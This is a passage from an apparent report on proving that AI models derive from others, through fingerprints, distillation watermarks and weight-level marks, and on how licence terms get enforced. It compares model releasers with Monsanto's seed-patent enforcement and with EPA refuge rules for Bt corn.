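A tester who can only put questions to a model can trace it more easily if the laboratory planted a fingerprint before release. For Alder, the laboratory could do this by training the model to answer a secret question with a secret phrase. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give the same reply. But further training can erase the association, and whoever runs the model can filter out strange questions or answers.

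Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, tried a less conspicuous fingerprint. They trained models to build the conclusions of their mathematical or medical answers on a private set of patterns of meaning, such as a particular way of relating a calculation to its result. The same pattern can appear in different words and different grammar. To check a suspect, they ask it 100 ordinary questions and count the conclusions that fit. They estimated that an unmarked model would produce a fitting conclusion at most 2.95 per cent of the time. To keep the chance of a false accusation below one in a thousand, they set the threshold at

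100 × 0.0295 + √(100/2 × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5,

rounded up to 22, and accuse a model only if it exceeds that.

The fingerprint was detected in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, including quantisation and further fine-tuning, and in no unmarked model. Student models also inherited it, even when only 5 per cent of their training examples came from the marked subject. However, the one-in-a-thousand figure depends on the 2.95 per cent estimate holding for every unrelated model. A developer who happened to prefer conclusions built in the same way could produce a model for which it does not hold.

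If the laboratory planted nothing in its model, a tester can compare the models' ordinary answers. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, give the suspect model and a pool of possible parents the same unfinished sentences and measure how much each candidate's continuations differ from the suspect's. Their software picks the closest candidate, then shuffles the distances among the candidates 1,000 times to see how often chance would make one stand out so clearly. If that happens less than 5 per cent of the time, the software adds the candidate to the list of likely parents, removes it from the pool and repeats the test. It can therefore find more than one parent, which matters for Mara's merge.

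The researchers tested the method on 455 models from Hugging Face with up to 3 billion weights, using the parents that uploaders had declared as the correct answers. When a pool of 50 models contained two true ancestors, the method listed both 96 per cent of the time, and its lists averaged 2.1 models. Its statistical guarantee covers missed parents but not false accusations, so it may list a model that is only a sibling or was trained on similar data. Qiu and colleagues describe such tools as a first screening before experts check by hand.

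Distillation needs a different comparison, because the student may have started from another model. Huang and colleagues calculate the probability that the suspected teacher would give the student's answers. Because most models answer easy questions alike, they repeat the calculation for reference models and check whether the student is unusually close to one teacher. They describe the results only as evidence of distillation, which is sensible because the test depends on choosing good reference models.

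### How a watermark passes to a student

The owner of a teacher model can make distillation easier to prove by watermarking its answers. **Watermark radioactivity** is the tendency of a student trained on such text to show a trace of the watermark. A simple version works like this:

1. Before the teacher picks each token, software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to put half the vocabulary on a "green list". It then makes green tokens somewhat more likely. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so no word is favoured everywhere.
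2. Dev collects the answers and trains his student to predict each token from those before it. Where the teacher chose a green token unusually often, the student learns to do the same. Dev doesn't know the key and sees only ordinary text.
3. The owner later gets text from the student, recreates the green lists with the key, and counts how often the student picks a green token. Each distinct context counts only once, because repeats would count the same coincidence several times.
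4. A student that never learned from the watermark should pick green about half the time. The owner calculates a **p-value**, the probability that such a student would score at least as high as the suspect did.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a cautious formula for the last step:

*p* = exp(−2*n*(*g* − 0.5)²),

where *n* is the number of contexts and *g* is the green share. If a student picks green 52 per cent of the time over 1,000 contexts, *p* is 0.45, which is no evidence at all. The same share over 10,000 contexts gives 0.0003. The bias can therefore be far too small for a reader to notice, provided the owner can collect enough text.

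Some watermarks don't change the teacher's probabilities. The key assigns each candidate token a random-looking number *R* between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest *R*^(1/*p*), where *p* is now the token's probability. Suppose "thus" has a probability of 0.6 and *R* = 0.5, while "so" has 0.4 and *R* = 0.8. The scores are 0.31 and 0.57, so the software writes "so". Averaged over many keys, it would still choose "thus" 60 per cent of the time. The owner tests for the watermark by checking whether the chosen tokens have unusually high values of *R*.

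*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that student models can also pick up a mark without training on another model's answers. The students picked it up from a model that only scored their work, and it remained detectable after further training.

### What the watermark tests detected

The strongest single result comes from *TextSeal*, a Meta study by Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026). Their watermark uses the *R* values just described but alternates between two keys so that the same question doesn't always get the same answer. They had a 14-billion-weight teacher solve mathematics problems and trained a 3-billion-weight student on 2,352 of its solutions. The student's score on a school mathematics test rose from 64.5 to 79.9 per cent, and the test for the watermark gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰.

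That number would be less decisive in a real dispute, because Sander and colleagues had the student's weights and the exact solutions it had trained on, and an owner usually has neither. The result also doesn't show what share of students the test would catch. They checked for false positives on a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages and found no more than the theory predicts, but that check didn't include models that hadn't trained on watermarked text.

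Xu and colleagues developed a method to make the mark easier for students to learn. It builds on antidistillation sampling but is meant to identify students, not harm them. The software uses a small stand-in student to estimate which green tokens a real student is likely to adopt, and favours those. In the most realistic test, the student came from a different model family and the tester saw only its answers. The method detected 55 per cent of 100 marked students and falsely flagged none of 100 unmarked ones, while an ordinary green list detected 24 per cent. With only 100 unmarked students, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

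This method also makes the teacher less accurate. At the strength used in that test, the teacher solved 67 per cent of the problems, compared with about 80 per cent with a weaker mark. The signal faded as the share of marked data in the training set fell. Xu and colleagues did not test what happens if the distiller rewrites the answers or trains the student further.

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, reports the largest of the three studies, which did test both. The researchers trained 50 students from each of 24 starting models on mathematics solutions watermarked with TextSeal. Their test calculates how a small, clean model's weights would move if someone trained it on the suspect's answers, rather than counting tokens. It makes the same calculation for teacher text watermarked with the real key and with 999 decoy keys, and removes the directions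 that clean models have in common. If the real key matches the suspect better than every decoy does, the p-value is 1/1,000.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the test detected 79 per cent of the student models when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45 per cent when it depended on three. An older test that counted tokens detected 29 and 1.3 per cent respectively. Most of the students it missed had learned little mathematics anyway. The next table shows how later changes affected detection, at a looser false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

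| What the distiller did | Caught, one-token watermark | Caught, three-token watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 100% | 95% |
| Quantised the student to 8 bits | 100% | 99% |
| Quantised it to 4 bits, by two methods | 59% and 100% | 25% and 79% |
| Trained it further by trial and error on mathematics | 100% | 93% |
| Fine-tuned it on mathematics in eight languages | 16% | 4% |
| Fine-tuned it on code and science | 1% | 1% |
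| Rewrote the teacher's answers mildly before training | 100% | 70% |
| Rewrote them moderately before training | 0% | 0% |

Moderate rewriting and ordinary fine-tuning are therefore inexpensive ways to defeat the test. Student models trained on rewritten answers even scored better at school mathematics than those trained on the originals. Quantising to 4 bits is a worse way to evade the test, because it badly damaged these small models.

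The tester also has to ask about the right subject. When Chang and colleagues tested the student models trained on mathematics with questions about code or ordinary conversation, they detected hardly any. Detection also depended on how much of the training data carried the watermark. It was no better than chance when at most a tenth did, but exceeded 90 per cent when three-quarters did. The test would therefore probably not flag an innocent developer who picked up a few watermarked answers from the web, but it might also miss a distiller who mixed several teachers' answers.

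The false positive rate varied with the key. At a nominal rate of 5 per cent, the typical key flagged 4.3 per cent of clean models, but the worst of 1,000 keys flagged about a quarter of them. An owner should test a key on many clean models before relying on it.

Commercial models have also begun to carry watermarks because of the EU's rules on labelling AI-generated text. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises marking in every Claude model launched in the EU since 2 August 2026. According to Android Authority, the company says its key gives only the likelihood that Claude wrote part of a text, and works poorly on short samples. Length is less of a problem when testing a suspected student model, because the tester can ask it for as much text as their budget allows.

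### Teachers with open weights

When the teacher's weights are public, these watermarks have the same weakness as antidistillation sampling. Dev chooses the software that picks each token, so he can leave out the watermarking key, and his student model then won't pick up the watermark.

Alder's laboratory would have to put the mark in the weights instead. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a method for doing this in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few for each token. The model's owner trains a few secretly chosen experts to favour words from a secret list. In one Qwen model, three of 1,020 candidate experts are marked. To test a text, the owner runs it through the marked model, sees where those experts would have been active, and checks whether the next words come from the list unusually often.

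Across eight models, the test detected 92.5 per cent of marked text at a nominal false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and the models lost 0.4 per cent of their accuracy on average. It still detected 60 to 66 per cent after 1,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, and about 80 per cent when the text came from students distilled from a marked model. A developer that releases open weights therefore has some chance of recognising Fay's model behind a company's website, or even Dev's student.

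The study assumes that the attacker stole a marked model and never had the clean one. A laboratory that publishes its weights would have to mark every version from the start, since anyone with both a marked and an unmarked version could compare them and find the altered experts. If somebody later works out how to remove the mark, the laboratory also can't replace it in copies that people have already downloaded.

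### When most flagged models are innocent

A test that is good enough for a single suspected model can perform badly on a whole platform. Suppose a host screens two million models, of which 10,000 are hidden derivatives of Alder. The test catches 90 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other models. It therefore flags 9,000 derivatives and 19,900 of the 1,990,000 other models. Only 31 per cent of the 28,900 flagged models come from Alder.

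| Test | Derivatives flagged | Innocent models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false positives | 9,000 | 19,900 | 31% |
| 90% detection, 0.1% false positives | 9,000 | 1,990 | 82% |
| 45% detection, 0.1% false positives | 4,500 | 1,990 | 69% |
| Two independent tests, each with 90% detection and 1% false positives | 8,100 | 199 | 98% |

Reducing false positives improves screening more than catching every derivative does. Adding a second test helps even more, but only if its errors differ from those of the first. Two tests that both misidentify sibling models as parents would wrongly flag many of the same models.

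How strongly a positive result supports descent also depends on why the tester chose the suspect. With these error rates, a positive result multiplies the odds of descent by 90. Those odds start at 1 to 199 on the platform, but if other evidence already puts the probability of descent at 50 per cent, the same result raises it to 99 per cent. Seed investigators usually started with similar evidence, such as a tip or the fact that a farmer had stopped buying seed.

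Cost is another reason to test only models that are already under suspicion. After roughly 450 hours of preparation, Chang and colleagues' test takes about 1.6 hours on one processor for each suspect. At two or three dollars an hour, testing one suspect costs less than $5, but testing two million would cost $6 million to $10 million. A host could instead begin by comparing weights, which requires no text from the models.

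### What a court or host would still need

A laboratory that goes to court with a p-value should expect questions about how it chose the key. Someone who tries 1,000 keys on a model that is not a derivative can expect to find one with a p-value of about 0.001 by luck. The laboratory can show that it did not choose the key this way by depositing the key and the test procedure with an independent party before it examines the suspected model. It should also report how often the test wrongly flags models of the same family, since US judges can consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence.

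The suspect model's weights and training records would usually provide better evidence than querying it further. A court can order a company to disclose them, and an independent expert can compare the weights without either side publishing anything. For a distilled student, the records should show where the training examples came from. A defendant without such records may be at a disadvantage, as Yiruike was in the Douyin case. A host can't order disclosure, but it can ask the uploader to explain a match before removing anything.

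Even conclusive proof that one model was derived from another doesn't show that its maker breached a licence. Monsanto could compare a field of resistant soybeans with its list of licensed growers, but anyone may build on a model released under Apache 2.0, so the laboratory that released it would still have to identify the term that the maker broke. Failure to give a required credit is easy to show, but to prove breach of a ban on distillation, the laboratory must also show that the maker had accepted the licence.

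Descent also doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Fay's fine-tune no longer refuses anything, and another fine-tune of Alder might refuse more than the original, yet both would match Alder's weights almost perfectly. A host worried about harm has to test what the model can do.

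## How seed companies and model developers have enforced their terms

A laboratory that can prove a model derives from its own and that someone broke its terms must still decide whether to act. Monsanto enforced its terms often enough to become notorious. Developers that release open-weight models have sent takedown notices, complained publicly or stayed silent, and as of December 2026 none appears to have won damages or an injunction over a derivative.

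### Monsanto's record

Between 1997 and 2010 Monsanto filed 144 infringement suits over its seeds and settled about 700 other disputes, according to figures that Noonan (2013) repeats from a later court case. The fullest account of what farmers paid comes from the Center for Food Safety, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops. Its *Seed Giants vs. U.S. Farmers* (Barker, Freese and Kimbrell, 2013) compiles the payments from court records and documents on Monsanto's website. St. Louis Public Radio's *Anonymous Tipsters Often Prompt Monsanto Farm Investigations* and the trade publication CropLife carried statements from Monsanto giving its side.

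| | Monsanto | Center for Food Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | 145 since 1997 | 144 by January 2013, involving 410 farmers and 56 small businesses |
| Results in court | Nine full trials, all won | 72 recorded judgments worth $23.7 million in total, the smallest $5,595 and the largest $3.05 million |
| Disputes outside court | Almost 700 settled | 2,391 to 4,531 "seed piracy matters" by 2006 |
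| Money | Proceeds go to youth programmes, including $900,000 in scholarships over seven years | Settlements worth an estimated $85.7 million to $160.6 million |

The two accounts agree on the lawsuits. The counts of nine trials and 72 judgments are compatible because a court can enter judgment without a full trial, for instance when the defendant doesn't respond.

The settlement figures are much further apart. Both ends of the critics' range average about $35,500 per matter, so the uncertainty is mostly about how many farmers paid. If only 700 did, the total at that average would be about $25 million. Some "matters" may have been investigations that ended without payment, which would make the critics' total too high. But $900,000 in scholarships is a small fraction even of the recorded judgments. Monsanto may not have collected every judgment, and the periods differ, but the gap is too wide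 for the scholarships to account for most of the money it collected.

In a statement reproduced by Hoosier Ag Today, Monsanto called its lawsuits a tiny number for a company with more than 250,000 American farmers as customers each year. Eleven suits a year is one for every 23,000 customers. But Monsanto investigated far more farmers than it sued, roughly 500 a year or one for every 500 customers, according to press reports and company statements cited by Barker and colleagues.

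The company mostly followed tips when choosing which farmers to investigate. Had it picked them at random, investigating one in 500 would have deterred few people. If 2,500 farmers save seed in a year and tips lead investigators to 400 of them, each seed saver has about a one-in-six chance of being investigated. At $35,500 per settlement, the expected cost of saving seed is then about $5,700 a year.

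### How an investigation worked

Many of Monsanto's cases began with a report from a neighbour. The company ran an anonymous telephone line for reports of saved seed, and by 2003 it had 75 employees and a budget of $10 million for investigating and suing farmers. That is $20,000 per investigation if spread over 500 investigations.

Investigators then checked whether farmers had planted more acres than their seed purchases would cover. The grower agreement let the company see the crop reports that farmers file with the US Department of Agriculture, which it could compare with sales records. If a farmer reported 1,000 acres of Roundup Ready soybeans but had bought seed for 400, the seed for the other 600 was unaccounted for. Purchases of glyphosate were another clue, and tests on plants from the field could confirm that they carried the trait.

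Monsanto then visited the farmer and usually offered to settle. A Monsanto representative told St. Louis Public Radio that a typical farmer would answer, "Yeah, you caught me. Let's get it behind us." Farmers also had financial reasons to settle. In one case that went to judgment, a grower named Thomason owed about $670,000 in damages to Monsanto and the cotton seed company Delta and Pine Land, plus $501,000 for lawyers' fees, costs and field tests.

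Monsanto also pursued people who clean harvested seed so that farmers can replant it, because one cleaner's records could expose many customers. It sued Maurice Parr, who ran a mobile cleaning business, for encouraging infringement. Parr spent more than $25,000 on lawyers before reaching a courtroom, and then settled. His records led to settlements with eleven customers, and he said he lost almost 90 per cent of his trade. In a similar case against a Missouri cooperative, Monsanto subpoenaed more than 100 farmers and five years of sales records. The cooperative settled in July 2008, and information from the case led to two lawsuits and 25 settlements.

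For models, the nearest equivalent to a seed cleaner is a company that fine-tunes or hosts models for others. Its records would show which customers had uploaded a copy of Alder, and the developer can sue the company more easily than it can sue those customers.

Some investigations went wrong. Barker and colleagues describe an Illinois couple who had never seen the grower agreement and found the husband's signature forged on it. They settled after running out of money. Monsanto suspected David Runyon, an Indiana farmer who bought unpatented soybeans from universities, partly because he bought glyphosate, but it eventually dropped the case. Farmers also accused investigators of trespassing and of posing as people conducting surveys. These are the farmers' own accounts, collected by the company's opponents, but a federal court also criticised Monsanto's "scorched-earth policies" and wrote that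 farmers caught saving seed were turned into "spies" against their neighbours.

Several states have passed laws on how seed companies may sample farmers' crops. The safeguards include written notice to the farmer, a state official present during sampling, and a matching sample that the farmer can have tested independently. An AI company that wanted to inspect someone else's servers would probably face demands for similar safeguards.

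### Infringement without payment in Canada

Percy Schmeiser, a canola farmer in Saskatchewan, had never bought Roundup Ready seed or signed an agreement. In 1997 he sprayed a few acres with Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller, and found that more than half of the plants survived. He saved seed from that field and planted about 1,000 acres with it the next year. Tests showed that nearly all of the new crop carried the trait for glyphosate resistance.

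Monsanto sued Schmeiser for patent infringement. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary, the trial judge ruled against him in 2001, barred him from using the seed, ordered him to hand over what he had left, and awarded the company $19,832, his profit on the crop.

In *Monsanto v. Schmeiser* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the finding of infringement 5-4. The majority held that someone who grows a crop containing a patented gene uses the gene, even though the patent doesn't cover the whole plant. Deeth Williams Wall's *Supreme Court Splits 5-4 and Upholds Patent on Genetically Modified Canola* explains that possession of the plants raised a presumption of use, which Schmeiser couldn't rebut. He maintained throughout that the seed had blown in or grown there without his knowledge. Monsanto replied on its website that he was "simply a patent infringer who knows how to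 tell a good story".

The court nevertheless cancelled the payment. Monsanto had asked for Schmeiser's profits instead of compensation for its own losses, and he had earned no more than he would have from ordinary canola. He hadn't sprayed the 1998 crop, so he gained nothing from the resistance. Each side also paid its own legal costs, which must have far exceeded the sum in dispute. Monsanto might have recovered about $15,000 by claiming the licence fee, then $15 an acre.

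The ruling still gave Monsanto the precedent it mainly needed. Canadian defendants typically stopped disputing validity or infringement afterward, according to *Accounting of Profits to Remedy Biotechnology Patent Infringement*. The Federal Courts Reports record a later case in which a court ordered a farmer who had grown Roundup Ready soybeans in 2004 to hand over $40,137.94 in profits.

The way the court measured Schmeiser's profit could prevent a releaser from recovering money. Suppose Quinn earns $50,000 from a service that runs on an unlicensed copy of Alder. If he could have earned the same with a free Qwen model, then on the court's reasoning none of that profit comes from Alder, so the laboratory might get an order to stop him but no money.

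### A promise not to sue over traces

Schmeiser's case alarmed farmers who didn't want modified crops but couldn't keep out pollen and stray seed. In 2011 a coalition led by the Organic Seed Growers and Trade Association asked a US court to declare that its members weren't infringing 23 Monsanto patents and that the patents were invalid. The plaintiffs listed in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Organic Seed Growers and Trade Association v. Monsanto Company* (2013) include the Center for Food Safety, so the center's figures on settlements come from a group that sued Monsanto.

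The farmers asked Monsanto for a formal promise never to sue them. Monsanto refused, but pointed to the policy on its website that it would not enforce its patents where "trace amounts" of its traits had reached a field by accident. Its lawyers added that the company did not intend to sue these farmers.

US courts hear only real disputes, so the case depended on whether the farmers faced a substantial risk. The Federal Circuit accepted that some contamination was inevitable, and noted that under its own precedents, replanting or selling even a very small quantity of patented seed could infringe. But it held that Monsanto's statements removed the risk. Under **judicial estoppel**, a party that wins a case by taking one position can't later take the opposite one, so the statements became binding when the court relied on them to dismiss the case. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal,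 according to Scientific American's *Monsanto Critics Denied U.S. Supreme Court Hearing on Seed Patents*.

The court took "trace amounts" to mean about 1 per cent, a figure the farmers had suggested and Monsanto hadn't contested. Above that level, farmers had no assurance that Monsanto wouldn't sue, a gap that Ohio State University pointed out. The court could not conclude that Monsanto had given up the right to sue someone who never buys modified seed but gradually accumulates more than a trace. Noonan reports that the company defined accidental infringers as those who don't spray their crop with Roundup, a definition that would have excluded Schmeiser in 1997.

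IPWatchdog's *Irrational Fear of Monsanto Does Not Support DJ* (2013) called the farmers' request unreasonable because a blanket promise would also have covered deliberate copying. That objection to their request is fair, but the promise they received excludes deliberate copying, and accidental growers can still rely on it.

A laboratory that releases a model could publish a similar promise. Developers who train on web pages will pick up some of Alder's answers without meaning to, so the laboratory could promise not to enforce its terms against anyone whose training data contains less than a stated share of those answers. If the share were low, the laboratory would give up little, because such small traces are hard to detect in a trained model.

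### Collecting from the grain buyer

In South America Monsanto relied less on pursuing individual farmers. Brazilian farmers were growing Roundup Ready soybeans smuggled from Argentina before the Brazilian government legalised the crop, so the company had neither sold them seed nor signed agreements with them. Instead, it made contracts with grain buyers and exporters, who deducted a royalty when farmers delivered the harvest. By 2012 the charge was 2 per cent of the sale for farmers who declared the trait, and 3 per cent for those who described their beans as conventional but whose beans tested positive for it.

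Farmers' unions objected that Brazil's law on plant varieties lets farmers save seed. A state judge agreed in 2012, but Brazil's Superior Court of Justice ruled for Monsanto in 2019. In Argentina, exporters tested deliveries for Intacta, a later Monsanto soybean, and charged farmers who hadn't paid for the seed. After protests, the government insisted in 2016 on authorising the tests itself.

The Brazilian royalty system needs no tips from neighbours and very few lawsuits, because there are far fewer large grain buyers than farmers, the buyer can deduct the royalty from the farmer's payment, and a strip test takes minutes. Model developers could similarly collect from the cloud companies that rent out access, as Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 tries to do. Both approaches miss anyone who doesn't sell through the intermediary, such as a farmer who feeds his soybeans to his own pigs or someone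 who runs a model at home.

### What happens to licences along the chain

For models, no list of lawsuits exists to count. Three audits instead examine whether licence terms survive as people build on one another's work.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the licence on each AI model with the licences in the software projects that used it. They collected records of 1.6 million models and 364,917 datasets, selected 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face, and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python programs that named them. They excluded programs without code that loads a model, which left 136,375 projects.

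Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5 per cent had a licence conflict. Most of these conflicts, amounting to 30 per cent of all links, involved a model under an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's or a RAIL licence, in a project under a permissive licence such as MIT. Only 0.4 per cent of the projects that used a model under an AI-specific licence had a licence of the same type.

The 35.5 per cent figure shows how often a user who reads only the project's licence would miss restrictions on the model it uses. It is not a rate of proven breaches, because it depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. The same links gave 1.1 and 3.2 per cent under two older sets of rules, which leave out real duties in AI licences. The new rules may overcount breaches, because a typical program doesn't contain a model's weights but downloads them from Hugging Face when somebody runs it. The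 MIT licence then covers only the program's own code, and a duty to pass on the model's licence may not apply, because the programmer hasn't distributed the model.

Laufer and colleagues looked at derivatives themselves, where the flow-down duty clearly applies. The licence label differed in 15 per cent of 320,065 links between parent and child models on Hugging Face, or about 48,000 cases. The researchers arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84 per cent of the changes went from a licence earlier in the order to a later one. Seven of the first eight licences were restrictive, and Gemma's came first. When models built on Gemma changed their label, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's use restrictions.

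Laufer and colleagues conclude that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. That seems right, although many uploaders may never have thought about enforcement. Some probably picked a familiar licence from a menu or meant it to cover only their own changes. Their motives matter less than the shift towards permissive licences, because anyone who downloads the derivative sees a permissive label and has no reason to look for stricter terms.

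People often ignore the conditions of permissive licences too. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In the chains where all three had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label, they searched the files for the full licence text and a copyright notice.

| | Checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
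|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The difference between models and applications probably comes from the platforms. GitHub users expect to find a separate licence file, while Hugging Face asks uploaders to put a licence label in the model's description. Large companies do no better than hobbyists. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, seven had both the licence text and the notice.

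The researchers then checked 2,104 cases where applications used the few models that did have both. Only 121 applications, or 5.75 per cent, kept the model's copyright notice. Some of the others may have had no duty to keep it, because a program that only downloads a model doesn't redistribute it.

The 2026 audit warns that people who rely on a bare label may not have a valid licence. A releaser that attached the label itself would have trouble arguing this in court, because users could reasonably take the label as permission. The missing files are a bigger problem for the releaser. If Alder's laboratory published the model with an Apache 2.0 label but no notice, it can hardly complain that Quinn failed to preserve one.

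### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

The best-documented dispute over a derivative's licence lasted a few days. On 19 March 2026 the company behind the AI programming tool Cursor, valued at $29.3 billion, launched a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own work. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn routed the program's traffic through a monitoring tool and found a model name that began "kimi-k2p5-rl".

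The name pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Its licence requires a product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Cursor's reported revenue was above that threshold, but its interface showed only "Composer 2". Moonshot initially raised concerns about a possible breach, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026).

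Cursor confirmed within hours that it had started from Kimi. One of its executives said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. A co-founder conceded, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base" (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026).

Moonshot then changed its tone and congratulated Cursor in a statement dated 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces. It said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting firm, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Neither side announced a lawsuit or a payment. Moonshot did not say in the statement whether the partnership had replaced the duty to display the name, so it remains unclear whether Cursor ever broke the licence. Cursor promised to name the base model next time.

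Publicity achieved in a day or so what might have taken a lawsuit years, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Cursor is a well-known company with business customers who care where its models come from, and it already had a commercial link to Moonshot. The discovery was also partly luck, because Cursor had blocked this kind of monitoring on its previous model and soon blocked it again.

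### Disputes that stayed out of court

Other disputes have followed a similar course when the accused had a reputation to protect. In May 2024 a small team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that reads images. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest noticed that it closely matched their own open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Llama3-V could also read ancient Chinese characters from bamboo strips, even though the Tsinghua group had scanned and labelled the strips itself and never published the data. Within days the team withdrew the model, and two of its members apologised.

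In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei denied that it had built Pangu by training another company's model further, but the denial did not resolve the matter. Alibaba took no public action and had little to gain from any, because it had released that Qwen model under Apache 2.0. Even if copying had been proved, Huawei's only violation would have been leaving out some notices the license requires.

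The use of Llama by Chinese military researchers shows that a developer may be unable to enforce its terms even when a breach is public. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogues. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. The researchers had described this work in a published paper. Meta's policy forbade military use, and the company called the work unauthorised. But a US judgment would have had no effect on a Chinese military institute, and Meta is not known to have sought one. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

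Takedown notices are cheaper than lawsuits, at least at first. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can ask a host to remove a file, and the host protects itself from liability by removing it quickly. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the host restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

In 2023, Meta gave its first Llama weights only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face. After GitHub removed one developer's download script, the developer argued that nobody owns copyright in weights. Meta didn't test the question in court.

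In October 2022, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5, which another company, Runway, had just published. Runway, which had helped develop the model, said it was entitled to release it, and Stability AI withdrew the request.

Mistral made little effort to enforce its terms when one of its unreleased models leaked. In January 2024 a quantised copy of the model appeared on Hugging Face under the name "miqu". Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it, but only suggested that the uploader consider giving credit. He also disclosed that Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2, so the leaked model was itself a derivative.

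Douyin's case against Yiruike in Beijing is still the clearest court win for a model developer, but Douyin had never released its model for others to use. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that developers had done no more than suspend accounts to enforce their terms, and this still seems to be true for open-weight licences.

### Why Monsanto sued and releasers don't

Monsanto lost a sale whenever a farmer replanted saved seed, so each case it won protected next year's revenue. A company that releases a model has already given it away and often benefits when others build on it. Cursor's choice of Kimi gave Moonshot a public endorsement that a lawsuit would have spoiled. Suing users could also drive them to a competitor, since a developer who dislikes Llama's terms can usually switch to a model under Apache 2.0. American farmers had little room to switch, because 93 per cent of the country's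 soybeans were genetically modified by 2010.

However, the lack of a price can't be the whole explanation, because programmers who gave their software away under the GPL have sued companies for breaking its terms and won, as Entr'Ouvert did against Orange. Nobody seriously doubted their copyright. A releaser that sues over weights risks a ruling that no such copyright exists, which would undermine its licence for every user. Monsanto took a similar risk when it sued Schmeiser, and a single judge's vote decided whether its patent covered what he had done. But Monsanto's business depended on the answer, so it had to take that risk. Most releasers can leave the question open and let the uncertainty discourage the more cautious users.

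Monsanto also knew where to find its defendants, who had land that a court could seize, while Quinn may have only a username. This difference explains why nobody sues hobbyists, but not why nobody has sued a company, since Cursor and Huawei are easy to find.

Proof may cost less for models than for seeds if the weights are available, because comparing two files takes minutes on an ordinary computer. It becomes expensive when the suspect keeps its model on its own servers. Without a lucky find such as Fynn's, the laboratory would need a court order to see the weights, and would first have to persuade a judge that its claim is plausible. Entr'Ouvert's case took 13 years, and most models stop being worth copying sooner than that.

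These obstacles are smallest when a developer claims money from a large company. Moonshot, for example, could sue a big cloud provider that sold access to Kimi K3 without the required agreement. The provider would be easy to identify, would advertise the model by name, would owe a fee that a court could estimate, and would find it hard to claim it didn't know the terms. If a developer does take a licence dispute to judgment, it is more likely to be a case like this than one about a fine-tune that no longer refuses anything.

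## Assigning public duties for derivatives

Monsanto's lawsuits protected its own revenue, but American regulators have also used seed contracts to protect other people. They made seed companies bind growers to rules that the growers had little reason to follow. They tried this with two kinds of corn, and it worked much better for one than the other.

### Refuges for insect-resistant corn

Bt corn has a bacterial gene for a protein that kills certain insect pests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates the protein as a pesticide, worried that the insects would become resistant. From 2000 it required growers in the main corn states to plant a **refuge** of ordinary corn on at least 20 per cent of their corn land, within half a mile of the Bt corn.

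A refuge supplies ordinary mates for the resistant insects that survive on Bt corn. Suppose that an insect needs two copies of a rare resistance gene to survive on Bt corn, and that one insect in a million has them. If 100 million insects hatch evenly across a farm that is 80% Bt corn and 20% refuge, about 80 survive on the Bt corn and 20 million in the refuge. Each resistant insect is outnumbered 250,000 to one, so it almost certainly mates with an ordinary one. Their offspring have only one copy of the gene, so Bt corn kills them.

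The EPA put the duty on the seed companies as a condition of approving the corn. They had to write the refuge requirement into their grower agreements, pay for a yearly survey of growers and visit some farms. A grower who broke the rules two years in a row lost access to the company's Bt corn for the next year.

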